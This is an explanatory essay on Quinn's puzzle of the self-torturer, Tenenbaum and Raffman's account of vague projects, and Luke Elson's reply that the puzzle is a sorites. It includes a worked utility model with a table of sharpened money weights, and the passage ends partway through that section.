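# Luke Elson's reply to Tenenbaum and Raffman on the puzzle of the self-torturer

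## What is the puzzle of the self-torturer?

The puzzle of the self-torturer is a thought experiment about a person who takes money for small, permanent increases in pain. Each increase looks worth the money, but together they ruin her life. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman hold that the case exposes a limit of the orthodox theory of rational choice, on which a rational agent maximises utility at every choice. They think many human projects are too vague for that theory. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), Luke Elson defends the theory and replies that the puzzle is an instance of the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap.

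### Quinn's case

The case comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). The self-torturer agrees to wear a medical device that sends an electric current through her body. A dial controls the strength of the current and has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. She starts at 0. Once a week she may turn the dial up by one setting or leave it where it is, but she may never turn it down. Each turn earns her $10,000. (Tenenbaum and Raffman offer her $100,000 a turn, which doesn't change the structure of the case.) Each week begins with a trial period in which she can sample and compare any settings before the dial goes back to where it was.

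Neighbouring settings feel the same to her, but settings far enough apart feel different. Quinn (reprinted in *Morality and Action*, 1994) supposes that the highest settings are so painful that she would gladly give up her fortune to return to 0. By then she has $10 million, earned over a little more than nineteen years at one turn a week. Stephen White, in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), thinks such small steps could add up to a ruined life, because the device hurts constantly for as long as she lives, and a pain like that need not be especially intense at any one moment. It is harder to say whether neighbouring settings can all feel exactly the same, but both sides think that a puzzle remains even if every turn hurts very slightly more.

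At setting 1 she would feel no worse than at 0 and would have $10,000 more, so she would rather stop at 1 than at 0. For the same reason, she would rather stop at 2 than at 1, and so on up to 1,000. Yet she would also rather stay at 0, with no pain and no money, than stop at 1,000 with $10 million, so her preferences are cyclic.

Quinn meant the self-torturer to resemble ordinary people. Most of us like to eat and also care how we look. One more bite gives pleasure and makes no visible difference to our appearance, but a great many bites do make a visible difference. Douglas Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, adds a public example, in which an official must decide how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever the number, she would rather order one citizen fewer, yet she prefers ordering everyone to ordering nobody.

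Everyone in the debate roughly agrees that the self-torturer should turn the dial a few times, take the money and stop well before the pain gets bad. White points out that this advice is hard to justify. To do so, we have to explain what mistake she makes if she goes all the way to 1,000, given that every single turn seemed sensible, and how it can be rational to stop at 300 when she prefers 301.

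### Why no utility function fits her preferences

Here, preferring A to B means ranking A above B all things considered and choosing A when offered the two. Each option in Quinn's case combines a level of pain with a sum of money. For example, stopping at 300 means living with the pain of setting 300 for life and having $3 million.

Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), explains how the self-torturer's preferences break this condition. She prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0, so if her preferences were transitive, she would prefer 2 to 0. She also prefers 3 to 2, so she would prefer 3 to 0. By repeating this reasoning, we can conclude that she would prefer 1,000 to 0, but she does not.

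A utility function assigns a number to every option so that the option an agent prefers always has the higher number. When the results of a choice are uncertain, its expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The orthodox theory has two parts: a rational agent's preferences fit some utility function, and at every choice she takes the option with the highest expected utility. Nothing in Quinn's case turns on chance, so here expected utility is simply utility. Write u(n) for the utility of stopping at setting n. The self-torturer's preferences would then require

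u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(999) < u(1,000) < u(0),

and u(0) would have to be smaller than itself. No numbers can do that. Nor does it help to weigh money or pain differently, since u(n) already stands for the value of the whole package.

Elson states the objection to the orthodox theory in terms of the rule of maximising. The rule seems to require the self-torturer to turn the dial every week, because $10,000 is worth more to her than a tiny increase in current. If she obeyed it, she would end in agony when she could have stopped after ten turns with $100,000. Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that a rational choice theorist would advise her to reconsider her preferences rather than keep turning the dial, since cyclic preferences are irrational.

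Orthodox decision theory counts the self-torturer as irrational because an agent whose preferences fit no utility function has nothing to maximise. This does not resolve the puzzle. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that the theory is consistent, but they find its verdict on her hard to believe. She likes money, dislikes pain, and will not accept a lifetime of torture at any price, and none of that seems irrational. Quinn thought it was bad faith to tell her to get better preferences when the question was how she should act on the ones she has.

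Mark Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, traces the cycle to two premises. The first is that it is rational to prefer the next setting at every point on the dial, and the second is that it is rational to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000. Few people would deny that a painless life is better than a rich one in agony, so a defender of the orthodox theory has to reject the first premise.

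### The money pump

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her where she began but poorer. Andreou traces it to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes and gives a simple example. Alex owns a type C computer and has $100 to spend. He prefers type B to type C, type A to type B, and type C to type A, and he would pay a dollar each time to get the one he prefers. He pays a dollar to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. He now has the computer he started with and $97, and he will repeat the cycle if the offers continue.

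Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) concludes that a person whose preferences run in a circle is open to blatant exploitation, so it seems that such preferences must be irrational. An obvious reply, which Tom Dougherty calls the foresight response in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, is that someone who foresees the exploitation can refuse to trade at all. Dougherty's own pump is meant to exploit even her, and others have built pumps for agents who correctly anticipate every offer.

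Quinn's self-torturer cannot be used as a money pump in the original case, because she can only turn the dial up. She finishes at 1,000, very rich and in agony, rather than back where she began. A money pump requires the further option of repaying everything, returning to 0 and starting again. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider this addition and find it hard to deny that a person who took the option, and was then ready to start turning the dial again, would be irrational. Repaying everything would only leave her with the money she started with, after nineteen years of mounting pain. She would end up poorer if she also paid extra for her release, as they suppose she willingly would.

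The puzzle does not depend on the pump, though. Even if she cannot go back, a self-torturer who follows her preferences one pair at a time ends up with an outcome she ranks below the one she started from.

### Quinn's own solution

Quinn accepts the cycle. He takes practical reason to be purely instrumental, serving whatever preferences a person has, and he assumes that the self-torturer has all the willpower she needs. He advises her to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stop there. The choice may have to be somewhat arbitrary, and White remarks of such plans that perhaps the best she can do is pick a setting more or less at random from an acceptable range.

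The difficulty comes when she reaches the point where she planned to stop, say 300, and prefers 301, exactly as she knew she would. On the orthodox theory, her earlier plan does not in itself bind her, and she should revise it if she would now do better by her own preferences. Quinn rejects this. He writes that a reasonable strategy that "correctly anticipated all facts (including facts about preferences) still ...", so only new information would release her. He calls this a "quasi-deontological" aspect of rational choice. In ethics, a deontological duty, such as the duty to keep a promise, can hold even when breaking it would have better results. Her plan has something like that force over her later choices.

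Portmore defends a principle that would give Quinn what he needs, a reason for the self-torturer to keep to her plan. If someone permissibly made a resolution in order to withstand a certain inclination, she has decisive reason not to reconsider it because of that inclination, unless something relevant has changed. When she made her plan, the self-torturer foresaw that she would want another $10,000. Portmore says his main ground for the principle is that it is intuitive, and a reader who finds the fresh-start view equally intuitive will want a further argument.

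White raises a different objection to Quinn, about a self-torturer who never makes a plan. She assumes that she will stop before the pain gets too bad, but she takes the money every week and finishes at 1,000. Quinn cannot say that her mistake was breaking a plan, because she had none. Her failure to make a plan doesn't explain the serious mistake either. If she makes no plan but stops in good time, she may deserve some criticism for carelessness, but she has still avoided whatever is so badly wrong with going to the end. White grants that making a plan is sensible advice, but denies that a broken plan explains the irrationality. His objection looks sound, because the disaster is the same with or without a plan.

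### The paradox of the heap

Quinn also noticed something about the self-torturer's preferences that matters a good deal for Elson's reply. There is, he says, "no empirically determinable first setting that he disprefers to 0". Setting 1 is better than 0 and setting 1,000 is worse, but no experiment would find the place where the one kind of setting gives way to the other. Vague words have the same blur, and philosophers have known since antiquity that it causes trouble. The classic argument, the sorites (from the Greek word for a heap), goes like this:

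1. 10,000 grains of sand form a heap.
2. For any number of grains, if that many form a heap, then one grain fewer still form a heap.
3. So five grains of sand form a heap.

The first two lines imply that 9,999 grains form a heap, and then that 9,998 do. After 9,995 such steps the heap is down to five grains. The second line is a tolerance principle, the claim that one small step never changes whether a vague word applies.

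Hrafn Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, lists the possible ways out of the sorites paradox. One can deny the starting point and say that there are no heaps, deny the tolerance principle, deny that the argument is valid, or accept the conclusion. Most theorists of vagueness deny the tolerance principle. If 10,000 grains form a heap and five do not, the principle must fail somewhere in between, but it is hard to believe of any particular grain that removing it turns a heap into something that is not a heap.

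Elson sorts theories of vagueness into two broad camps. Indeterminists say that there is a smallest number of grains that form a heap, but that it is indeterminate which number it is, perhaps because the meaning of "heap" depends on how people use the word and their use has never settled the matter. Epistemicists say that the cut-off is exact and that we do not know where it lies, and perhaps cannot know. Both recognise a borderline zone, a range of cases in which it is indeterminate or unknowable whether the word applies. And both hold that the tolerance principle, taken as a claim about every number of grains, is false: it fails somewhere in the borderline zone, even though nobody can say where. (Raffman has a view of her own here. *Vagueness* (2026) counts her among the contextualists, who think that the context shifts slightly each time a speaker applies the word, so that the principle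 trades on an ambiguity.)

The self-torturer's reasoning resembles a sorites. It starts from a setting at which another turn is clearly a good idea, proceeds by steps that each seem harmless, and ends somewhere terrible. If the resemblance is more than superficial, "another turn is always worth it" is a tolerance principle too. It would be false, however convincing it sounds at each setting, and the orthodox theory would not require her to go on to the end. Quinn's counterexample would then fail, removing the need for binding plans or any other departure from maximising. If her reasoning is not a sorites, defenders of the theory still have to explain why such ordinary preferences are irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that it is a sorites, but discuss the comparison only in a single footnote. Elson's paper tries to show that the footnote is wrong.

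## How do Tenenbaum and Raffman solve it?

### The orthodox solution they reject

Tenenbaum and Raffman want more from the orthodox theory than the verdict that the self-torturer is irrational. If she is making a mistake, the theory should explain what it is and why it looks so sensible. They closely examine one attempt to explain it, Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), which traces the mistake to the assumption that neighbouring settings feel the same.

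Arntzenius and McCarthy alter Quinn's trial period. The self-torturer now tries the settings in different orders, and each time she describes what she feels as "not painful", "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Afterwards she gets a record of how often she used each description at each setting. She describes settings 0 and 1,000 very differently, so the frequencies must differ between at least two adjacent settings. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, she calls one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time, and calls both "slightly painful" the rest of the time. She notices no difference when she compares the two directly, but the record is evidence of one. She should therefore expect a little more pain at the higher setting and weigh it against the money. At some setting, $10,000 will no longer be enough to make up for the added pain.

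Tenenbaum and Raffman show that the increments cannot all be too small for indirect comparisons to reveal, though Quinn had hoped they could be. Suppose that neighbouring settings always feel the same, and that whatever feels the same as one of two neighbours also feels the same as the other. Then setting 0 feels like 1, so it also feels like 2, then 3, and eventually 1,000, which contradicts the description of the case. Some neighbours must therefore differ in how they compare with a third setting. Both sides accept that the self-torturer could detect these differences, but they disagree about what this means for her choices.

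Tenenbaum and Raffman first suggest that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels right now. The record shows that she would sometimes describe the two settings differently on other occasions, but she may still feel no difference now. Caring only about the present is possible, but odd for somebody choosing a pain that she will have for the rest of her life.

Their next reply concerns smoking. Many people think that no amount of pleasure from cigarettes makes up for lung cancer, but would always rather smoke the next cigarette than not. If smoke does gradual damage, Arntzenius and McCarthy can say that such people overlook a small harm each time. Suppose instead that each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of starting a cancer and gives the same pleasure. Then there is no hidden tipping point to discover, because every choice is exactly like the one before.

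If a cigarette gives pleasure e and carries a risk p of cancer, which would be a loss of L, smoking it is worthwhile when e > pL. The pleasure of N cigarettes is Ne, which is more than NpL, and the chance that they cause cancer is at most Np. So if one cigarette is worth its risk, any number of them is worth the combined risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that, leaving aside exact indifference, the orthodox theory allows a smoker with stable preferences only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits for her health seems perfectly rational. Tenenbaum and Raffman see the same pattern in a parent who skips the car seat on one short trip and a driver who speeds a little to get to one meeting.

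This example shows that finding hidden differences in pain will not remove every puzzle with this structure. It doesn't refute Arntzenius and McCarthy's account of the self-torturer, since they don't discuss cases of this kind and might treat them separately. An orthodox theorist could also say that real smokers who quit early enjoy the later cigarettes less, though Tenenbaum and Raffman rule this out by stipulation.

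Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a self-torturer who can feel every turn very slightly. Arntzenius and McCarthy expect that another $10,000 will matter less to her as she gets richer, until it no longer makes up for a slight increase in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she might not reach this tipping point before she reaches settings at which she would give all the money back. If her preferences fit a utility function, however, she must reach it first. With u(n) as before,

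u(1,000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1,000) − u(999)].

The left side is negative, because she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so at least one bracket on the right is negative too. This means at least one turn of the dial makes her worse off by her own standards. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this turn would then be a bad bargain even if nobody ever offered her another.

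### A single offer and a series of offers

To show how implausible they find this, they describe Barry, who has chronic back pain about as bad as the pain at a setting where a self-torturer might sensibly stop. Researchers testing a drug offer him $100,000 to take one injection, which will worsen his back condition too slightly for him to feel. Enough injections would leave him in such pain that he would gladly return the money, but the researchers are trustworthy and want to give him only one. Surely Barry may accept, and arguably he would be irrational to refuse.

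Tenenbaum and Raffman turn this judgement into a principle they call Non-Segmentation. A rational self-torturer who faces the whole series must stop before the last setting, but in any isolated choice between neighbouring settings she may, or even must, take the money.

They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer. He makes the same choices as Quinn's, but he never remembers the earlier ones, has good reason to blame his pain on an accidental injury, and expects no further offers. If he goes on to the end he will be in agony, but it is hard to call him irrational, since each offer looked like an excellent one-off bargain. An ordinary self-torturer who makes the same thousand turns does seem irrational. The pain and the money are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from her knowledge that she is making a series of choices. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that the orthodox theory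 cannot account for this difference. If stopping at 301 is better than stopping at 300, it is better whether or not she has already turned the dial 300 times, and she remains free to refuse the next offer.

White thinks that anyone who denies Non-Segmentation in effect denies that there is a puzzle to solve. Tenenbaum and Raffman make the slightly weaker demand that a solution either respect the principle or explain why it seems plausible. A defender of the orthodox theory could therefore reject the principle if she explained its appeal.

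### Vague projects

Their own solution begins with an ordinary activity, writing a book. Nothing settles exactly how good the book has to be or how long it may take. Finishing it requires a great many working sessions, but the writer could have skipped any one of them and still finished. On many occasions she would rather do something else, because this particular session is so unlikely to matter. If she always acted on that preference, though, there would be no book, and she would rather work at every opportunity than never write it. (Tenenbaum and Raffman admit that this last condition is stronger than they need, since a life of constant writing might be very unpleasant.)

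Suppose she is reading the newspaper one Sunday afternoon. She thinks of reading one more article but goes back to work instead, purely for the sake of the book. Once the book is finished, she realises the extra article would have done no harm. She is unlikely to regret her decision, and Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational in that.

A vague project, in Tenenbaum and Raffman's sense, requires a pattern of activity over time. Some vague goals don't require this. Someone might want to give hair-growth products to all and only the bald, and although "bald" is a vague word, a single press of a button could conceivably complete the task. Having several chances to act isn't enough either. A man who wants to buy milk on his way home passes seven shops and can skip any of them, but if he has skipped six, he must stop at the seventh. The writer, by contrast, never faces a moment at which she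 must write or fail to finish the book, or at least none that she could identify. Tenenbaum and Raffman call her working sessions "general means" because she must take enough of them, but no particular one is necessary.

They conclude that we can judge what she does from two perspectives. From the extended perspective, we ask whether her actions over the whole period of writing, taken together, can be expected to produce an acceptable book. From the momentary perspective (they call it "punctate"), we ask how each option she has now would serve her ends.

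From the extended perspective, the only requirement is the familiar principle of instrumental reason, that you take the means your end requires. For her, this means working often enough, but she doesn't have to work at any particular time, such as four o'clock on Sunday. If she always had to do whatever she most preferred at the moment, though, she would read one article after another and never meet the requirement. So it must at least be rationally permissible for her to work when she would rather read. These permissions have limits. She may not go on typing while someone she loves is trapped in a burning building, and if she is on her deathbed with no hope of finishing, the project gives her no reason to spend her last hours on it.

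It follows that a writer who never finishes may be irrational even though she did nothing irrational at any moment. Each time, she was permitted to work but not required to. Her failure lies in the pattern of her choices, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call "top-down irrationality". They believe most theorists tacitly assume that a course of action can be irrational only if some step in it is. They say Paul Weirich states this assumption openly. On his view, a rational agent should swim the English Channel only if starting, continuing and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

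*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have vague projects. It suggests that our interest in avoiding pain is "not vague but merely graded", and that it would be strange to write a book with the goal of reaching some vague level of sufficiency. If the writer wants the book to be as good as possible, given what else she could do with her time, then one more hour of work may improve it a little, and she can weigh that improvement against the pleasure of reading the newspaper. This is a serious worry for Tenenbaum and Raffman, because their permissions depend on there being some end for which "enough" is the right measure. But it does not settle the matter, since plenty of people want a decent income or a tidy house without wanting as much income or tidiness as they can get.

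### Enough money and not too much pain

The self-torturer has two projects of this kind. She wants to make enough money, and she wants a life relatively free of pain. If she keeps accepting offers, she will fail at the second project, but no single turn of the dial will ruin it. That project therefore permits her to stop at any point, even though she would prefer the next setting. If it were her only project, she could refuse every offer, but she also has to make enough money, so she may not stop too early. She is rational if she ends up with acceptable amounts of money and pain. If she goes to 1,000, she is irrational, and we don't need to find the turn at which she went wrong.

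Barry has a single offer rather than a series, so there is no pattern of accepting that could wreck his life. His project of avoiding pain therefore gives him no permission to refuse, and he should take the money. If scientists were running similar experiments all over his university, he could refuse. The solution thus satisfies Non-Segmentation.

Quinn gave the self-torturer preferences and said nothing about projects, so Tenenbaum and Raffman may seem to have changed the case. They reply that preferences alone don't make a puzzle, since anyone can invent a person whose preferences are circular. The self-torturer's preferences are puzzling, they argue, because they seem so reasonable, and they seem reasonable because we take her to be committed to a life without much pain. This is plausible, but it makes the solution depend on a claim about why her preferences seem reasonable.

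On this view the self-torturer doesn't need a plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare her to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent him from finishing, but he usually stops in time, without choosing the moment in advance. Some psychological mechanism makes him stop when he does. It doesn't justify stopping at that exact moment, but it doesn't have to, because to be rational he needs only to stop at an acceptable point.

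Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast their solution with Michael Bratman's. Bratman thinks that the self-torturer should plan a stopping point and keep to it, because she can expect to regret abandoning the plan. Once past her planned setting, she would probably slide all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person should expect herself to slide like that. If she planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26, she has more money and an acceptable level of pain, and they cannot see what she did wrong. They allow her to make a plan, which may save her the trouble of deliberating every week, but they do not require one.

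There is also no best place to stop, since she prefers the next setting to any acceptable one. Assigning weights to her two projects would not help, because vague projects don't order the settings in a way that would let her calculate an optimum. Rationality does require her not to pursue ends that she knows she cannot achieve together. A man who wants as much money as possible and no pain has to revise at least one of these aims when he hears about the device, but he may not be able to work out which by instrumental reasoning alone. The account therefore doesn't determine whether to stop at 50 or at 300. White finds the account incomplete and proposes judging the self-torturer by the plans that it would have been reasonable for her to adopt at the outset, whether or not she adopted one.

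In their footnote on the sorites, Tenenbaum and Raffman consider the suggestion that the self-torturer is moving along a series of pains, from clearly bearable to clearly unbearable, and trying to decide where the bearable ones end. They answer that this leaves out something crucial, because at every step she must also decide whether a small increase in pain is worth the money at that point on the dial. They take this further decision to be the source of the puzzle. Her task does differ from merely sorting pains into two groups, but they do not explain in the footnote why "worth the money" could not be vague in the way that "bearable" is.

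### Tenenbaum's later theory

In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) summarises the general theory he went on to develop in the book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). Orthodox theorists begin with preferences at a moment and ask which choice best satisfies them. Tenenbaum begins with actions that take time, such as baking a cake, and asks whether the agent is taking sufficient means to complete them. A baker may stop to listen to the radio, and there is no exact millisecond at which he has to switch it off, but if he listens for too long there will be no cake. Someone can therefore be rational at every moment of a period without being rational over the whole period. According to its abstract, the book's chapter on Quinn's case, *Indeterminate Ends and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, defends this claim as one that any proper solution must accept.

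In the book, Tenenbaum adds that managing such projects well takes the virtue of practical judgment, the ability to do enough toward an end over a long period when no particular moment demands it. People who lack this virtue to some degree can rely on policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A strict policy makes failure less likely but leaves less room for other ends. Plans are thus useful aids for imperfect agents, which fits the earlier view that a self-torturer may make a plan but need not.

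In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum denies that he has been "playing tricks with vague predicates" and adds that repeated gambles produce a very similar structure. The smoker, for example, makes the same bet with each cigarette. Such cases make the puzzle somewhat less like the heap, but perhaps not much less, because the smoker's total risk still rises in small steps from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable.

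Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, shares much of this approach but thinks Tenenbaum asks too little of the self-torturer. Suppose she would find setting 0 satisfactory and setting 20 great. If she needs only a satisfactory outcome, she may stay at 0, which seems irrational when something great is available. Andreou proposes that when every option is worse than some other, an acceptable one must fall squarely within the highest category available, whether that is "great" or merely "bad". The self-torturer can meet this standard even though she always prefers the next setting, because many settings may count as great.

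Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that such categories apply within a single end. A sum of money can be small or significant, and a pain can be slight or severe, but he doubts that anything would ground a verdict of "great" on the combination. He would reject the strength of the self-torturer's desires for money and comfort as a ground, because he thinks strength of desire has no role in instrumental reason. He allows that the two views may be little more than notational variants. Andreou's example still has force. A person who can call one package of money and pain great and another just satisfactory has made the kind of judgement that Tenenbaum doubts has any ground, and most people regularly make such judgements about jobs and houses.

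Andreou also questions whether someone can be irrational over a period but at no moment within it. A would-be author who spends decades watching television may, on any given evening, already be frittering away her life, which is irrational even if that evening's viewing is not irrational in itself. Tenenbaum answers that she cannot be accountable that evening for frittering away her life, because it is not yet settled that she is doing so. If she later reforms and writes the book, it will turn out that she was not. He adds that weakening his claim would do little damage to his theory. Andreou accepts that the longer course of action may explain why the author is irrational on a particular evening, and not the other way round.

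## How does Elson argue that the puzzle is a sorites?

Tenenbaum and Raffman's footnote relies on the self-torturer's repeated judgement that more pain is worth the money. Elson replies that most vague projects don't involve such a judgement, so the footnote can't support a general conclusion about them. He also argues that the footnote fails even for the self-torturer, because "worth the money" can be vague too and can produce its own sorites.

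The claim about the self-torturer matters more because the orthodox theory is supposed to cover every rational choice. As Elson admits, a single real counterexample would refute the theory, no matter how many other vague projects turned out to be ordinary sorites.

### The shepherd and his cairn

Elson's first example is sleep. You want a restful night, but you also want to stay up as late as you can while still getting one. One more minute awake can't make the difference between a restful night and a bad one, so you stay up another minute. If you keep reasoning this way, you will still be up at dawn. Refusing to reason this way at all doesn't help either, because then you would never leave your bed.

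His main example comes from a 1979 essay by Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones to guide him in the hills. If he works all day, he will have one by nightfall. But finding a stone takes time and effort, and one stone never turns a pile into a heap, so he seems to lose nothing by starting a few minutes later. The same is true of the next stone and the one after it, so he never begins. Eventually it is clearly too late, and then there is no point in moving any stones at all. (Tuck, in *Free Riding*, later used the sorites to question a larger claim, that it is rational to benefit from a collective project without contributing when one's own contribution would be negligible.)

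Elson begins with an exact version of the case. A shepherd called John has ten hours until nightfall. A cairn of 15 stones is worth 200 utils (units of utility) to him, but only if he finishes it in time. Each stone takes 30 minutes to move, and he loses 4 utils each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television show. Once he starts, he cannot stop.

If John starts at once, he moves 20 stones and ends up with 200 − 80 = 120 utils. If he watches television for 2.5 hours first, he moves exactly 15 stones and gets 200 − 60 = 140. If he waits three hours, he has time for only 14 stones, which don't make a cairn and would lose him 56 utils, so he would do better not to start.

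The rule of maximising gives the right answer here. Every half-hour, John can start or wait. Waiting saves him 4 utils, so it is better unless he could finish a cairn by starting now but not by starting half an hour later. This is true only once, after 2.5 hours, so that is when he should start. (Elson leaves aside the wisdom of allowing some time for accidents.)

Now suppose that nobody has fixed how many stones make a cairn. Twenty are clearly enough and five are clearly too few, but anything from 13 to 17 is a borderline case. John may still think that removing one stone from a cairn always leaves a cairn, a tolerance principle Elson calls Cairn-Tolerance. If it were true, John could always wait another half-hour without losing his cairn, and each wait would save him 4 utils. It would be better to build with 19 stones than with 20, better with 18 than with 19, and so on down to five. John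 would wait all day, apparently following the orthodox theory.

But Cairn-Tolerance is false. It holds for large piles, which are still clearly cairns without one of their stones, and trivially for small piles, which weren't cairns to begin with. It fails somewhere in between, though it is indeterminate or unknowable where. If the smallest cairn has 17 stones, John should start after 1.5 hours, and if it has 13, he should start after 3.5. Either way, there is a time when he should stop waiting, even if nobody can say when it is, so the orthodox theory does not imply that he should wait all day.

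Elson calls this a practical sorites because John, on the hillside, has to either start or not start. He can't just say that a pile of 15 stones is borderline, as he could in a seminar on vagueness.

As the footnote describes, the shepherd goes along a series from clear cairns to clear non-cairns and tries to decide where the cairns end. Elson thinks that many of Tenenbaum and Raffman's own examples are similar, and that their writer has to decide where the books end and the non-books begin. The comparison is imperfect because John's cairn is worth 200 utils or nothing, while a writer usually cares how good her book is as well as whether it counts as a book. Still, the shepherd's case shows that some vague projects lead to a sorites.

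### Two kinds of desire

Elson agrees with Tenenbaum and Raffman that the self-torturer isn't looking for the last bearable pain. A rational self-torturer would stop long before her pain became unbearable. So if her reasoning is a sorites, the vague expression in it must be something other than "bearable".

John also has to make comparisons, because he must decide whether another half-hour of television is worth having one stone fewer. But his answer depends entirely on whether the smaller pile would still be a cairn. The self-torturer can't settle her comparisons by answering a yes-or-no question like this.

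Elson explains the difference by distinguishing binary desires from essentially comparative ones. A binary desire is either satisfied or not. Elson would like to go to Churchill, Manitoba, and see the polar bears, and either he will or he won't. The shepherd's desire for a cairn is also binary, even though "cairn" is vague. An essentially comparative desire is a desire for more of something, or for less of it, with no threshold that counts as enough. Someone might prefer seeing larger mammals to seeing smaller ones, and so prefer an elephant to a polar bear and a polar bear to a Scottish wildcat. We can't say outright whether a polar bear satisfies this desire, because that depends on the alternative. The self-torturer's desires for more money and less pain are comparative. (Elson allows for exceptions at the extremes, since a person might not care whether she had one trillion dollars or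 two.)

This distinction explains what each of them should do after going too far. If John has waited three hours, he should go on watching television, because part of a cairn is worth nothing to him and his desire for a cairn no longer gives him a reason to act. A self-torturer who has turned the dial too often should not treat the damage already done as a reason to keep turning it, because she still wants less pain and each further turn makes her worse off.

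Although Elson does not say so, this creates a difficulty for Tenenbaum and Raffman. On their view, a project gives no permissions once it is out of reach, and a self-torturer at setting 700 can no longer have a relatively painless life. If money were the only other thing she cared about, their account would seem to imply that she should keep taking the next $10,000. They could answer that she also wants to keep her pain from getting much worse, but that desire is close to the comparative one Elson describes.

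*Do we have Vague Projects?* holds that our interest in avoiding pain is merely graded. Elson thinks that even if this is right, vagueness arises when the self-torturer weighs pain against money.

### An exact self-torturer

As with the shepherd, Elson begins with an exact version. He assumes three things about the self-torturer. She cares only about money and pain, so her net utility is the utility of her money minus the disutility of her pain, and it is zero at setting 0. The first few turns are worth taking, so she is better off at setting 2, with $20,000, than at 0. Her net utility is negative at some later settings, because she would rather be back at 0.

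He then picks functions that fit this description. At setting x, her money is worth 5x utils and her pain costs her e^(W(50)x/10). Here W is the Lambert function, and W(50) is the number that gives 50 when multiplied by e raised to that same number. It is about 2.861, so the pain is roughly 1.33^x. (Elson gives the base as about 1.333.) At setting 0 this formula makes the pain 1 rather than 0, so we have to subtract 1 to satisfy his assumption that she starts from zero. Her net utility is then

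u(x) = 5x − (e^(W(50)x/10) − 1).

Each turn gives the self-torturer 5 utils' worth of money, but it also adds more pain than the turn before. The first turn adds only 0.3 utils' worth of pain. The tenth adds 4.3, so it is still worth taking, but the eleventh adds 5.8 and is not. Her net utility is 32.9 at setting 9, 33.5 at setting 10 and 32.7 at setting 11. From setting 16 onwards it is negative. Elson chose W(50) to put the peak at setting 10, where the slope of the pain curve is exactly 5.

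In this version, the orthodox theory implies that she should turn the dial ten times, take the $100,000 and stop, which is sensible. Maximising doesn't lead her into agony, because it rules out the eleventh turn.

For the self-torturer to gain at first and lose later, either the pain curve or the money curve has to bend. If every turn brought the same gain from money and the same loss from pain, either all the turns would be worth taking or none would. Elson admits that his functions are arbitrary. They would be absurd on a real dial, since the pain at setting 1,000 would be a number with 125 digits, but a gentler curve could put the peak at 300. He thinks that other functions satisfying his three assumptions will produce a graph of much the same shape, as long as they have no sudden jumps.

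The self-torturer in this model has transitive preferences. She prefers setting 10 to setting 11, so it is false that another turn is always worth taking. Elson's critics question whether he may assume this, but if he may, he only has to explain why the false claim looks true.

### Adding vagueness

Few people could say exactly how much lifelong pain they would accept for $10,000. Elson finds it plausible that our preferences are not completely determinate and knowable, and that the setting at which the pain begins to outweigh the money is therefore vague.

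In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson describes the same kind of vagueness in an ordinary choice. Katie is choosing between an expensive trip to see polar bears in Churchill and a cheaper one to the beaches of Florida. She cares about price and adventure, but the "exchange rate" between them is vague. Price may count 0.5 or 0.6 times as much as adventure. If one trip is better at 0.5 and the other at 0.6, it is indeterminate which is better for her. Some comparisons are still clear. An expensive and boring holiday, for example, is worse than the Churchill trip at either rate.

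The self-torturer's exchange rate between money and pain can be vague in the same way. Elson gives no figures for this, but it is easy to add some to his model. Suppose that the money from one turn may be worth 4, 5 or 6 utils to her, and that nothing about her settles which. Each of these weights is a sharpening, one admissible way of making her vague preferences exact. With the same pain curve as before, her net utility is:

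| Setting | Money weight 4 | Money weight 5 | Money weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 23.1 | 31.1 | 39.1 |
| 9 | 23.9 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 33.5 | 43.5 |
| 11 | 21.7 | 32.7 | 43.7 |
| 12 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |

The best setting is 9 if the weight is 4, 10 if it is 5, and 11 if it is 6. On every sharpening, the self-torturer gains by going from 8 to 9 and loses by going from 11 to 12. Settings 9, 10 and 11 form the borderline zone.

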